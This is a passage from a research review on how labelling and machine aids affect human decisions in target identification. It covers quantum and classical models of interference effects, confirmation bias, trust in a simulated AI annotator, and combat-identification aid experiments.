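Being told by the computer that a narrow face was "bad" instead of "good" raised the attack rate by 29 percentage points. Responding to this label made sense because it gave the face's true group, but people responded too little. To win as often as possible, they would have had to attack every face labelled "bad" and none labelled "good".

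People attacked narrow faces 24 percentage points more often after saying "bad" than after saying "good", although their own label should have made no difference. Wang and Busemeyer had suspected from the first experiment that people treat their own guess as if someone had told them the answer. If people did so completely, the two columns would match. The gap between 0.61 and 0.69 indicates that they distinguished somewhat between a guess and a fact.

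The 24-point gap may also overstate the effect of labelling. The computer assigned its labels at random within each face shape, so the difference between being told "bad" and being told "good" is caused by the label. But participants chose their own labels, and someone who happened to feel suspicious on one trial may have both said "bad" and attacked because of that suspicion. Even so, the pattern resembles the one in Meyer and Kuchar's review, where people gave too much weight to worthless aids, except that here the worthless advice came from the participants themselves.

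Told trials produced an interference effect too, of 0.03 for narrow faces and −0.03 for round ones. This is much less puzzling. The computer called 60% of narrow faces bad, whereas participants left to themselves called 76% of them bad. Applying the attack rates from the told trials to the participants' own labels gives

0.76 × 0.69 + 0.24 × 0.40 = 0.62,

which is close to the 0.60 that people showed on direct trials. The same sum for round faces gives 0.35, against 0.37 on direct trials. People who decide without a label seem to be more confident about the group than the odds justify, and the computer's labels correct them.

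### Two models without interference

The dispute over theory is about the smaller effect, the one that appears when people give their own label. Townsend and colleagues had proposed a Markov model, in which each step depends only on the one before. The face leads to a belief about the group, and the belief leads to an action. If φ is the probability of each step, G and B are the two beliefs and A is attacking, then

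φ(A) = φ(G) × φ(A | G) + φ(B) × φ(A | B).

This is the law of total probability again, so the model allows no interference. The model also implies that people who believe a face is bad will attack at the same rate whatever its shape, but the rates in the table above differ (0.61 for narrow faces, 0.53 for round). Wang and Busemeyer fix this by letting the attack rates depend on shape. However, they prove that no Markov model of this task can produce interference, however many mental states it includes, as long as the step from belief to action works the same way on both kinds of trial.

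In a signal-detection model, the face itself determines both answers. Each face is a point in a space of features. One boundary separates faces that the person calls bad from those they call good, and another separates faces they attack from those they don't. On label-first trials,

P(attack) = P(face in attack region and called good) + P(face in attack region and called bad).

The right-hand side is the chance that the face falls in the attack region, and labelling the face changes that chance only if it moves the boundary.

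Two results count against the idea that stating a label makes people require stronger evidence before attacking. If it did, they would attack fewer round faces as well as fewer narrow ones, but the average for round faces barely changed. People who became more cautious with narrow faces should also tend to be those who became more cautious with round ones, but in the first experiment the correlation between the two effects was slightly negative, at −0.16. This second result is weaker evidence than the first because measurements based on 17 trials would hide much of any true correlation.

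### The quantum model

Wang and Busemeyer favour a model that uses mathematics from quantum physics but does not require the brain to be a quantum device. *Quantum Cognition* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2022) reviews the wider research programme, which applies the rules of quantum probability to human judgement.

The quantum model differs from the Markov model mainly in assuming that participants have no definite belief about whether a face is good or bad until they have to label it. Until then, they are in a superposition, a state in which both answers remain possible and both affect what they do next. In the Markov model, participants already believe one or the other before anyone asks, and only the researcher doesn't know which.

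The calculation gives each step an amplitude, written ψ, in place of a probability. An amplitude is a complex number, which one can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction. Squaring the length gives the probability. On label-first trials, the person settles on one belief, so the model squares each route to an attack separately and adds the results:

P(attack) = |ψ(G)ψ(A | G)|² + |ψ(B)ψ(A | B)|².

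On direct trials, it adds the arrows first and then squares:

P(attack) = |ψ(G)ψ(A | G) + ψ(B)ψ(A | B)|².

Expanding the square gives the label-first total plus an extra term,

2 × |ψ(G)ψ(A | G)| × |ψ(B)ψ(A | B)| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two arrows. If they point in similar directions, they reinforce each other and people attack more often on direct trials. If they point in opposite directions, they partly cancel out. At 90 degrees the extra term is zero, and the law of total probability holds.

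In the 2009 data, the two routes have probabilities of 0.19 × 0.43 = 0.082 and 0.81 × 0.64 = 0.518. The lengths of the arrows are the square roots of these probabilities, 0.286 and 0.720, and twice the product of the lengths is 0.41. To produce the observed gap of 0.09, cos θ must be about 0.22, or an angle of about 77 degrees.

This is a fit rather than a prediction, because the simple model does not determine the angle in advance. Other angles would have given an attack rate as low as 0.19 or as high as 1. Fitting the results for the round faces in the same study requires an angle of about 88 degrees, and fitting those for the narrow faces in the first 2016 experiment requires about 84 degrees.

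The full version, the belief-action entanglement model, tracks four combinations of belief and action (good and attack, good and withdraw, bad and attack, bad and withdraw). One parameter sets how attractive it is to attack a face believed to be bad, and a second, usually negative, does the same for a face believed to be good. A third, the entanglement parameter, aligns beliefs with actions, so that someone inclined to attack is also inclined to think the face is bad. The model produces interference on label-first trials only if the third parameter isn't zero and the first two don't balance.

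Busemeyer and a colleague had built the model for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which people choose differently when they don't know the other player's move. On that basis, the 2009 study predicted that interference could occur with faces, but the model did not predict which faces would show it. After seeing no interference for round faces, Wang and Busemeyer required the two attractiveness numbers to balance for round faces but not for narrow ones, so the model assumed this result.

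In a harder test, they fitted five parameters in each model to the second experiment, then used the same values to predict the third. The Markov model fitted the second experiment better, with a typical error of 2.4 percentage points against 6.1 for the quantum model, but predicted the third slightly worse, with an error of 6.8 points against 5.8.

Interference may explain little of the quantum model's narrow win. When the payoff rose from 60% to 80%, the attack rate for narrow faces after a "bad" label rose from 0.66 to 0.75. The Markov model predicted a much steeper rise, from 0.55 to 0.77, and the quantum model predicted almost no change, from 0.69 to 0.68. Both were wrong about how people respond to a higher payoff, but the quantum model's error reduced its fit less. The quantum model also predicted an interference effect of 0.02 for narrow faces at the 80% payoff, where the average effect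 was zero. When Wang and Busemeyer fitted both models to all the data from the two experiments, both fitted about equally well.

### Classical replies

In 2022, Fisher, Houpt and colleagues, a group that includes US Air Force researchers, showed that a model based on ordinary probability can also produce the effect. Their paper, *A comparison of quantum and multinomial processing tree models of the interference effect*, proposed that people can change their minds before acting. A person forms a view of the face, then either keeps it, with probability c, or switches to the opposite view. The same happens on direct trials, but the person doesn't report the first view.

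If c is the same throughout, there is no interference. Fisher and colleagues therefore assume that people are surer of one particular judgement, the one they make when they call a narrow face good aloud. Let k be the chance of sticking with that judgement, j the share of narrow faces that people first take to be bad, and a(bad) and a(good) the attack rates that go with the final view. Subtracting the model's label-first equation from its direct one leaves

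interference = (1 − j) × (k − c) × [a(bad) − a(good)].

The assumption is plausible, since calling a narrow face good means going against the obvious cue, and someone who does so may be reluctant to change their mind. But Fisher and colleagues introduced it to match a result they already knew, and their evidence for it is thin. People attacked 37% of the time after calling a narrow face good themselves and 40% of the time when the computer had called it good. The model treats the lower rate as a sign of greater certainty.

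The mechanism may also be too weak to produce all the interference that Wang and Busemeyer observed. Attack rates on the told trials in the second experiment were 0.69 and 0.40. For the equation to match the 0.61 that followed people's own "bad" labels, c has to be about 0.72. Even if nobody took back a "good" label, the interference would then be 0.24 × 0.28 × 0.29, or about 0.02, half of what was observed. These are rough calculations from group averages, and Fisher and colleagues report that their model fits the data about as well as the quantum one.

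The models fit the data too similarly to choose between them, so the researchers compared how many patterns of results each could produce. An effect can be positive, negative or absent for each of two face shapes and two kinds of label, which makes 81 possible patterns. The quantum model with Wang and Busemeyer's constraint and the change-of-mind model can produce the same 27. The quantum model's predictions are more concentrated on a few of these, so its success is slightly more impressive. Without the constraint, the quantum model can produce all 81, so hardly any experiment could count against it.

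For the second classical model, Fisher, Borghetti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Classical and Quantum Probability Accounts of the Interference Effect in Decision Making*, assume that memories follow ordinary probability but that people retrieve them with random errors. This model can also produce every pattern. However, whatever its parameter values, it implies an equality between conditional attack rates that earlier data violate. A commenter on the researchers' conference talk took the equality to mean that a given label should lead to the same attack rate whether the person or the computer supplied it. If so, the model can't explain a result such as 0.61 against 0.69.

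Older research on categories suggests a simpler account. Wang and Busemeyer cite experiments in which people who were unsure of an object's category settled on the most likely one and ignored the rest. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* (Chen, Ross and Murphy, 2014) studied how people use categories in decisions with short stories, including one about a teacher who has room for only one book and can't remember whether she is meeting a science or a business student. Someone who considered only the most likely category would treat every narrow face on direct trials as a Lork, and so attack at the rate that follows a "bad" label. The results of the first two 2016 experiments came close to this (59% against 58%, then 60% against 61%). But this habit doesn't explain the results for round faces. The same person would treat every round face as an Adok and attack 33% of them in the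 second experiment, whereas the actual figure was 37%, the same as the label-first total.

Zheng, Busemeyer and Nosofsky (2023) return to the two-stage task in *Integrating Categorization and Decision‐Making* because, they say, few studies have examined how categorising and deciding interact. Nosofsky had already developed a model without quantum probability for the related problem of guessing an object's features when its category is uncertain, and Wang and Busemeyer had called for it to be compared with theirs.

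The best argument for the quantum approach is its breadth. Its supporters use the same few rules to explain why the order of two questions changes the answers, why people misjudge the probability of combined events, and why they behave as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. Fisher and colleagues concede that classical modellers have a separate model for each effect and no unified account. This breadth is a reason to keep working on the quantum model, but it isn't evidence that the model describes what people do when they look at a face, and the present data on that task don't favour it by much.

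### How much applies to combat

The attack rates measured in the experiments stand even if the quantum account is wrong. People were slightly less likely to attack the faces most likely to be hostile when they had to label them first, at least when the payoff was uncertain. Designers and testers of identification procedures should therefore not assume that adding a labelling step leaves decisions unchanged. The trials in which people were told the label matter more in practice, and every theory discussed here allows that a supplied label could change what people do.

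Some later writing greatly overstates the effect. Humr, Canan and Demir (2025), in *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making*, write that participants "reversed their behaviors" when the categorisation step was removed. Even in 2009, the attack rate on narrow faces rose only from 60% to 69%, and most of the attacks would have happened either way. Researchers have also applied the same approach to decisions about AI advice, as in Humr and Canan's *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

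There is good reason to doubt that a figure such as 4 percentage points would hold in a warship's operations room. The participants in 2016 were students with an average age of about 20, and for nearly all of them the only consequence of a decision was a picture on a screen. Attacking a narrow face was rewarded 54% of the time and withdrawing from it 46%, so the choice hardly mattered and a small influence could easily change it. Both mistakes carried the same penalty, and neither had consequences like those of shooting down an airliner. Participants also could not wait for more evidence or answer "unknown".

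Payoffs in combat are also less random once the target's category is known. A crew will usually be right to fire on an incoming bomber it has correctly identified, and always right not to fire on a correctly identified airliner. This is closer to the 80% condition than to the 60% one, and at 80% the average effect of people's own labels disappeared. However, that result comes from only one comparison, and the students in it still had to guess the group.

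Experience may even reverse the effect. Wang and Busemeyer describe a study by Di Nunzio, Bruza and Sitbon (2014) in which online workers sorted 82 news articles. Some workers judged only whether an article was about shipping, and others first judged whether it was about crude oil. Ordinary workers showed a large positive interference effect, but those with the website's "master" status showed a negative one. Sorting news articles is very different from air defence, but if experienced workers can differ from beginners in this way, a result from students is a poor guide to what trained operators will do.

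Epping and Busemeyer (2021), in *Comparing Markov and quantum random walk models of categorization decisions*, suggest that quantum probability governs categories people can't put into words, while classical probability governs those with a rule they can state. If correct, this would limit the military relevance of quantum models, because a logic tree that sorts aircraft by transponder reply, height and route consists of stated rules and so should not produce quantum interference. However, the instructions for the face task also gave people a rule they could put into words (narrow faces tend to be Lorks), and the effect still appeared.

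In the experiments, the same person gave the label and chose the action, whereas in a real engagement the officer with authority to fire often receives a label that another person or an aid has already assigned. The told trials come closest to that situation. In those trials, a single word from the computer raised the attack rate on identical faces from 40% to 69%. But the computer was always right about the group, so participants never had to decide what to do with a label that might be wrong.

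## How a label changes later confidence and the reading of new evidence

Evidence keeps arriving after a crew has labelled a contact. An aircraft marked "hostile" may turn away or start answering the radio, and someone has to decide whether the label still fits. Since the label adds no information, it shouldn't change how much weight people give to later evidence. Psychologists have tested whether it does, mostly using moving dots and streams of numbers.

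### Evidence for and against a choice

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out or overweight evidence that supports a belief, and to avoid or discount evidence against it. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018) studied how people weight evidence in *Confirmation bias through selective overweighting of choice-consistent evidence*, using judgements that participants had no personal reason to defend. Talluri describes one of the tasks in *Our own choices generate biases for subsequent decisions*. Participants watched a stream of numbers. Halfway through, they said whether the average was above or below 50, and at the end they estimated the average of the whole stream. Numbers on the side they had chosen counted for more in the final estimate than numbers on the other side. The researchers found the same bias when people judged directions instead of numbers.

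Someone who says "above 50" halfway through will usually give a high final estimate too, but this is ordinary consistency and shows no bias. They said "above" because the early numbers looked high, and those numbers belong in the final average. To find a bias, the researchers had to look at how people used the numbers that came after the choice. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, a later paper from the same research, sets out the model:

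estimate = w₁ × (average of first half) + w₂ × (average of second half) + noise.

The researchers fitted this model once to trials in which the second half fell on the side the participant had chosen, and again to trials in which it fell on the other side. The bias is the difference between the two values of w₂. Someone who weighs everything equally has a w₂ of 0.5 in both cases.

Suppose instead that w₂ is 0.6 for numbers that agree with the participant's choice and 0.4 for numbers that don't (both figures are invented). The formula uses each number's distance from 50. The first half averages 54 and the participant says "above". If the second half averages 58, the true average is 56 and the participant's estimate is 56.8. If the second half averages 42, the true average is 48 and the estimate is 48.8. Both estimates are too high, although the participant saw every number.

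The formula has no constant term, so a participant who shifted every estimate towards the chosen side would also show a gap between the two weights. The gap alone therefore doesn't prove that people process contrary numbers differently. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* reports recordings of brain activity that showed no sign that the brain registers contrary evidence less precisely, but clear signs that it makes less use of that evidence. It also notes that such a bias can help in some conditions, but can make a false belief persist when the situation has changed, as when a command post has become a clinic.

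Selective weighting is dangerous in an engagement because it can make mixed evidence look like confirmation. Suppose an officer thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that an aircraft is hostile, and labels it hostile. Four more observations arrive. Two should each triple the odds and two should each divide them by three, so the chance that the aircraft is hostile should stay at 75%. If the officer gives the contrary observations half their proper weight, each divides the odds by √3 instead of 3. The odds then rise to 9 to 1, and the officer becomes 90% sure that the aircraft is hostile.

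A general loss of sensitivity to new evidence would make an officer slow to correct a wrong label, but it wouldn't make the officer surer of the label without reason. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* cites research in which people became less sensitive to new information after making a choice. An officer who gave all four observations half their weight would stay at 75%.

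People in the number task also had to look at every number, whereas a drone crew can choose where to point its camera. A crew that looks mainly for signs of hostility may gather one-sided evidence even if it weighs each sign correctly. American investigators named confirmation bias as a factor in the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, but a number task can't measure how strong the bias is in a trained crew.

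### Choosing and later confidence

*Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* describes a 2015 experiment in which Kvam, Pleskac, Yu and Busemeyer tested whether making a choice changes how confident people are a moment later. Participants watched a cloud of dots in which between 2% and 16% moved together to the left or right. After half a second, a tone sounded. In one condition, participants then had to choose left or right. In the other, they pressed a button the researchers had specified beforehand, which required a key press but no decision. Up to a second and a half later, another tone prompted them to rate their confidence from 0 (certainly left) to 100 (certainly right).

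The Markov models tested in the face experiments predict that, if the dots alone determine how belief changes after the tone, the ratings will have the same distribution in both conditions once the researchers pool the people who chose left with those who chose right. The distributions differed. According to *On the use of discrete-time quantum walks in decision theory*, the earlier choice either strengthened or weakened later confidence, depending on how much time had passed.

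Kvam and colleagues explained this with a quantum model, but selective weighting could produce some of the effect under ordinary probability. If choosing "left" makes leftward motion count for more, the change in belief no longer depends only on the dots, and the Markov prediction fails. Selective weighting should raise confidence after a choice, whereas a general drop in sensitivity could lower it, because people would gain less from the dots they saw afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that a choice affects later confidence, but much weaker evidence about why. The quantum model also treats choosing "left" as the same thing as giving a rating below 50, a simplification that *On the use of discrete-time quantum walks in decision theory* calls "somewhat artificial".

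### Agreeing with an AI's annotation

In these experiments people chose their own labels, but an analyst working with an aid more often has to say whether somebody else's label is right. In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (*Entropy*, 2024), Scott Humr and Mustafa Canan of the US Naval Postgraduate School tested how making that judgment affects trust. Their 192 participants were 149 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 43 students at a graduate school for military officers.

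Participants acted as imagery analysts and saw 21 pictures on which an AI had apparently marked and counted objects. The AI was simulated, and the researchers set its accuracy at 48% without telling participants that figure. They told participants that the annotations came from several systems, but not which system had produced which, so that nobody could learn how reliable any one system was. Every picture was ambiguous in some way, or had overlapping annotations that could hide details.

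One group had to agree or disagree with each annotation, while the other only had to acknowledge it. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to delegate the decision to AI. Delegating meant the AI would catalogue the image as marked, to speed up future processing. The survey software made participants spend a set time on this rating, from 5 to 35 seconds. Humr and Canan counted any rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate.

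| Delay | Agreed with the AI | Delegated after agreeing | Delegated after disagreeing | Delegated, whole agree/disagree group | Delegated, acknowledge-only group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 71% | 60% | 14% | 46% | 41% |
| 10 s | 85% | 71% | 21% | 63% | 61% |
| 15 s | 62% | 62% | 21% | 47% | 46% |
| 20 s | 68% | 60% | 24% | 49% | 49% |
| 25 s | 86% | 72% | 29% | 66% | 62% |
| 30 s | 83% | 71% | 16% | 62% | 59% |
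| 35 s | 79% | 67% | 13% | 56% | 53% |

The large gap between people who agreed and people who disagreed shows only that people acted consistently with their judgments, since anyone who thinks an annotation is wrong has a good reason not to delegate. The effect of having to judge is the difference between the last two columns, which averages 2.6 percentage points. It reaches about five points in the predicted direction, but at 20 seconds it is half a point in the opposite direction. Humr and Canan describe this as a consistent boost to trust. One of the two anonymous reviewers of *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* called the interference effects "negligible" and the use of Mechanical Turk problematic.

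The reviewer has a point about the size. Humr and Canan give no significance test for the difference, but we can make a rough estimate. If the groups were equal in size and each delay covered three pictures, each percentage in the last two columns rests on about 288 ratings. Chance would then produce differences with a standard deviation of about 4 points at any one delay, and about 1.6 points in the overall average. The second figure is probably too low, because it treats every rating as independent when some people habitually use the top of a scale. Six of the seven differences point the same way, but the same people supplied all seven, so this is weaker evidence than it would be from seven separate groups. If the agree/disagree group happened to include a few more people who give high ratings, it would score higher at nearly every delay.

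The face experiments avoid this problem because the same people made decisions with and without labelling. Humr and Canan randomly assigned people to groups, so their comparison is fair, but it needs a larger sample to detect an effect this small.

The cut-off of 75 is also debatable. Humr and Canan chose it partly because many ratings were high, and partly because earlier research suggested that people trust a machine only when it is right 70% to 80% of the time. But a machine's accuracy is a different quantity from a person's stated willingness to delegate, even if both run from 0 to 100. Still, the cut-off doesn't seem to have created the effect, since Humr and Canan report larger differences with cut-offs of 50 and 60, and the average ratings were also higher in the agree/disagree group.

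Participants agreed or disagreed before the timed rating began, so the delay shouldn't have affected how often they agreed. Yet agreement ranged from 62% to 86% across delays, far more variation than chance would produce. Most likely, some delays were paired with more convincing pictures, so differences between rows may reflect the pictures rather than the time people had to think.

This matters for the model that Humr and Canan fitted to the results, which combines the quantum and Markov approaches:

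dρ/dt = −i(1 − α)[H, ρ] + αL(ρ).

Here ρ represents the person's state of mind across 21 levels of willingness to delegate. The part containing H makes that state swing back and forth, like someone wavering, and the part containing L makes it settle. The number α sets the mixture, from 0 for pure wavering to 1 for pure settling. Humr and Canan's best fit has an α of 0.21. They adjusted five numbers to match 14 average ratings, and the typical error was still about 6 points, if their errors are in points on the 100-point scale. In the model, changes between delays come from the passage of time, but the pictures may have caused them.

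The experiment did not measure whether judging the annotations led to better decisions, but the published figures offer some evidence. Participants agreed with 76% of the annotations on average, although only 48% were right. Even if they accepted every correct annotation, they must have accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Greater willingness to delegate to such a system would be a step towards misuse, though participants had no record from which to work out how little trust it deserved.

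The decision to delegate was only about cataloguing a picture and, as Humr and Canan acknowledge, had no consequences. Someone willing to let software catalogue an image may be much less willing to let it choose a target. Humr and Canan also warn against generalising beyond still images.

Later work by the same researchers mostly builds on the theory. In *Impact of Language Manipulation on Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Dubois and Raymond, two students advised by Canan and Humr, reworded the question to refer explicitly to trust. *A Quantum Decision Approach for Human-AI Decision-Making* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) proposes measuring the "rational prediction deviation" that arises when a person leans towards one answer, an AI recommends another, and the person can't consider both perspectives at once. *System Level Intervention for AI-Supported Decision-Making*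 proposes a "quantum cognitive alignment layer" for military decision support, which would identify where to intervene. These proposals are ideas for research, and an average difference of 2.6 points, which may be due to chance, is weak grounds for redesigning a military system.

### Whether the person or the aid should go first

Humr and Canan also suggest that people should decide before they see an AI's label. This suggestion doesn't depend on quantum probability. A person who hasn't seen the label can't copy it, so agreement between the person and the AI is stronger evidence that the label is correct.

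Suppose an aid labels 1,000 contacts as military or civilian and gets 90% right. A reviewer working alone would get 80% right, and their mistakes are independent of the aid's. In one procedure, the reviewer records a label before seeing the aid's. In the other, the reviewer sees the aid's label first and accepts it in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

| | Reviewer labels first | Aid's label shown first |
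|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and aid agree | 740 | 870 |
| Both give the same wrong label | 20 | 60 |
| Reviewer and aid disagree | 260 | 130 |
| Aid is right in a disagreement | 180 | 90 |

If a third person could settle every disagreement correctly, 20 wrong labels would remain when the reviewer goes first and 60 when the aid does. But having the reviewer go first produces twice as many disagreements to settle. A headquarters with a week to plan a strike might have time for this, but a warship's crew with ten minutes probably wouldn't.

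If the reviewer instead has the last word and never reconsiders, the final list would contain 200 wrong labels when the reviewer goes first, compared with 150 when the aid goes first and 100 if everyone accepted the aid's answer. Selective weighting makes this a real concern, because someone who has committed to a label may discount a machine that contradicts it. Asking the person to go first therefore reduces one kind of automation bias but can encourage disuse of the aid. Which effect matters more depends on how good the aid is and how the organisation handles disagreements.

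*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* directly tested whether the timing of advice matters, using a large online sample. Participants tried to detect deepfakes, which are images or recordings faked with AI. Some received an AI's advice while deciding, and others after an initial evaluation. The advice improved detection, but its timing didn't affect performance. This result counts against treating "human first" as a remedy in itself. The two procedures could still produce different mistakes, because copying fewer wrong answers from the AI could be offset by wrongly sticking to one's own answer more often. The study also didn't test showing people a finished label before they had looked at anything, and advice given during a decision is milder than that.

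The order of two judgements can matter even when no machine is involved. *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making* cites a 1997 Gallup poll that asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half heard Clinton's name first and half heard Gore's, and the order made a difference of 15 percentage points. An opinion about a politician can't be checked against a correct answer, so the poll can't show which order leads to better judgements.

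Operators also can't judge a track for themselves first when the system labels every track before they see it. Designers could hide the label until the operator has entered a judgement, but this would take time. Some experiments on aircraft identification have participants answer alone before they see the aid's advice, which makes it easy to count how often the advice changes their minds. Those counts might not apply to an operational system that shows its label straight away.

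### What an "agree" button does

In many procedures, a person has to confirm a machine's label. This step could stop some wrong labels, make the person more committed to the label they confirm, or do both.

The click was a poor check in Humr and Canan's experiment, because participants accepted more than half of the wrong annotations. They had only an ambiguous picture and the AI's marks to go on, with no second sensor or report to compare. They also faced no penalty for agreeing wrongly and could not ask for a better image. A reviewer with better information and more time might catch far more errors.

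There is little evidence that pressing "agree" commits a person to a label. Talluri and colleagues' results suggest that a person who has pressed it might discount later evidence against the label, but their participants chose their own labels. Humr and Canan's participants judged labels chosen by somebody else, but saw no new evidence afterwards. An experiment could combine the two designs by asking people either to accept an aid's label or only to acknowledge it, then showing them further evidence and measuring how much weight they gave to the parts that contradicted the label.

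An organisation may also want a person to click "agree" for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Humr and colleagues reproduce a list, by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and others, of nine roles a person can play alongside an algorithm. These include correcting its errors, slowing the process down, taking the blame, and serving as proof that somebody looked. A person who clicks "agree" can fill the last three roles without ever stopping a wrong label.

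## Combat identification experiments with imperfect aids

Friendly fire in the 1991 Gulf War persuaded Western armies that ground troops needed something like the identify-friend-foe (IFF) systems that aircraft already carried. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes the early attempts. Crews fixed fluorescent orange panels to their vehicles, but dust and smoke often hid them. A later American system sent a coded query to the target and lit a lamp in the gunner's sight if a friend answered. If nothing answered, a recorded voice said that the target was unknown. By 1995, the US Army Research Laboratory had studied how this information affected speed and errors in a simulated tank engagement.

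Other researchers then varied how often the aid was right. They usually simulated the aid with a program that made mistakes at a rate they chose. Much of the later work on trust in military AI draws on these experiments, though most of them predate modern image recognition. Replications with current AI systems are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026.

### Following an aid that is often wrong

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*, showed 91 students 226 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma. The students judged whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier, either unaided or with an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

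Misuse (accepting the aid's answer when it was wrong) was more common than disuse (rejecting it when it was right) at all three levels of accuracy. The students adjusted little to how accurate the aid was.

The aid's accuracy also determines how many chances people have to make each kind of mistake. Over 226 slides, a 90% accurate aid is wrong about 23 times, and a 60% accurate aid about 90 times. Someone who accepted the aid's answer on 80% of slides, regardless of what they saw, would follow about 18 wrong answers from the better aid and 72 from the worse one. This person's misuse rate, the proportion of wrong answers they followed, would be the same with both aids. An ideal user's misuse rate would fall as the aid got worse, because a less accurate aid deserves less weight.

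The students had to detect soldiers but did not have to tell friends from enemies or fire at anyone. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people treat a machine's answer than of how often they would shoot their own side.

The type of error an aid makes may matter as much as how often it errs. *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009) describes an experiment in which an aid gave its recommendation before people saw each image and decided whether it contained an enemy target. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the type of error it made, and compared four theories of trust. They concluded that only a theory with more than one process could explain the results. In such a theory, false alarms mainly make people less willing to act on an alarm, while misses mainly make them less willing to relax when there is no alarm. If so, users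 who are told that an aid is "75% reliable" also need to know which type of error it tends to make. The paper calls its evidence "conclusive", which is a strong claim for a single experiment.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied a simulated version of the rifle-mounted device discussed earlier, which labels a target as either "friend" or "unknown". Bryant (2009) summarises the results in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the final report of the Canadian defence project that included this work.

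Participants in a simulation decided whether to shoot at figures, using more and less reliable versions of a combat identification aid. The experimenters told some participants how reliable the aid's "unknown" answer was and left the others to judge from experience. They measured reliance by comparing each participant's response bias with the ideal bias for that version of the aid.

Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. Those told the true figure adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately, though not necessarily perfectly. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that disclosure helps, and it suggests that some misuse and disuse comes from not knowing how good the aid is.

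People who believed that the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not strongly related. Bryant takes this to mean that belief affects reliance through trust. Belief and reliance should then still be related, but more weakly. If belief correlates with trust at 0.5, and trust with reliance at 0.5, a simple chain implies a correlation of 0.25 between belief and reliance, which an experiment with a few dozen people would often miss. The results fit Bryant's explanation, but correlations can't establish which came first. Some people may say that they trust an aid because they have noticed themselves following it.

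The worked example from the theory of ideal use gives an idea of how much disclosure could help. In it, half of 1,000 contacts are hostile, the soldier's own eyesight has a sensitivity of 1.5, and killing a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy. The soldier chooses the best cutoff for the answer rate they believe is correct, but they may be mistaken about that rate.

| Friends who really answer | What the soldier believes | Friends attacked | Enemies left alone |
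|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 39 | 6 |
| 90% | 67% | 25 | 34 |
| 67% | 67% | 82 | 34 |
| 67% | 90% | 129 | 6 |

A soldier who overestimates the worse device makes 135 mistakes, compared with 116 if told the truth about it. Disclosure would reduce the number of friends attacked from 129 to 82, but would let 28 more enemies go. For a soldier who underestimates the better device, disclosure would also reduce the total number of mistakes, but 14 more friends would be attacked because the soldier would fire more readily at silent contacts. An army that wants disclosure to reduce friendly fire therefore has to check whether its soldiers overestimate or underestimate their device, and whether they regard attacking a friend and letting an enemy go as equally bad.

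The figure soldiers are given for how often "unknown" means an enemy also has to fit the place where they fight, because the same device's "unknown" is less likely to mean an enemy where most contacts are friendly. Experimenters control the mix of targets, so they can give participants the correct figure. A commander could safely tell soldiers what proportion of friendly transponders answer in tests, but the soldiers would still have to combine that with a guess about who is nearby.

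The Toronto researchers also tested whether differences between their simulated aid and real prototypes affected the results. They varied how the aid was activated and what form its answer took. According to Bryant, these changes affected how much participants said they trusted the aid but generally did not change how much they relied on it. A designer who looked only at the trust ratings could have spent money improving a feature that had no effect on whom participants shot.

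The researchers nevertheless recommended that a manually operated aid confirm that it has sent its query. If a device answers "unknown" by leaving a lamp dark, then without confirmation a soldier who has not pressed the button properly sees the same dark lamp as one who has queried an enemy.

### Showing reliability on the sight

If an aid's reliability changes during a patrol, a reliability figure given in the briefing becomes outdated. The Toronto group therefore considered ways to show current reliability on the device. One was a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell. The others showed reliability as a proportion, either on a continuous scale or in separate segments.

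Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested the degrading graphic against the continuous scale, and published the fuller account in *Beyond Identity* (2011). They also compared two layouts. In the integrated layout, a single element showed both the aid's identification of the target and how reliable that identification was. In the separated layout, the user had to combine information from two elements.

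Bryant reports that the degrading graphic increased participants' sensitivity, their ability to tell friends from enemies, and that the integrated layout led them to rely on the aid more appropriately. Designers therefore can't assume that a display that improves sensitivity will also improve reliance, or the reverse.

The result for layout makes sense, because users can't read the identity on an integrated display without also seeing how reliable it is. With separate elements, a hurried user can read the identity and skip the reliability. The gain in sensitivity is harder to explain, because both displays gave the same information about reliability. Users may have been able to take in the degrading graphic more quickly while watching a target. Bryant gives no figure for either benefit, so we can't tell from the summary whether a new display would be worth the cost of fitting it to thousands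 of rifles.

Real-time displays also require knowing how reliable the aid is at each moment, which is harder outside the laboratory. The experimenters knew because they had set the simulated aid's reliability themselves. A real device would have to estimate its reliability from things such as range, weather and the number of allied troops carrying transponders, and it could not detect that a particular friend's transponder had a flat battery. If the estimate is wrong, a display that looks trustworthy could encourage the misuse it was meant to prevent.

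### A detector that favours one kind of target

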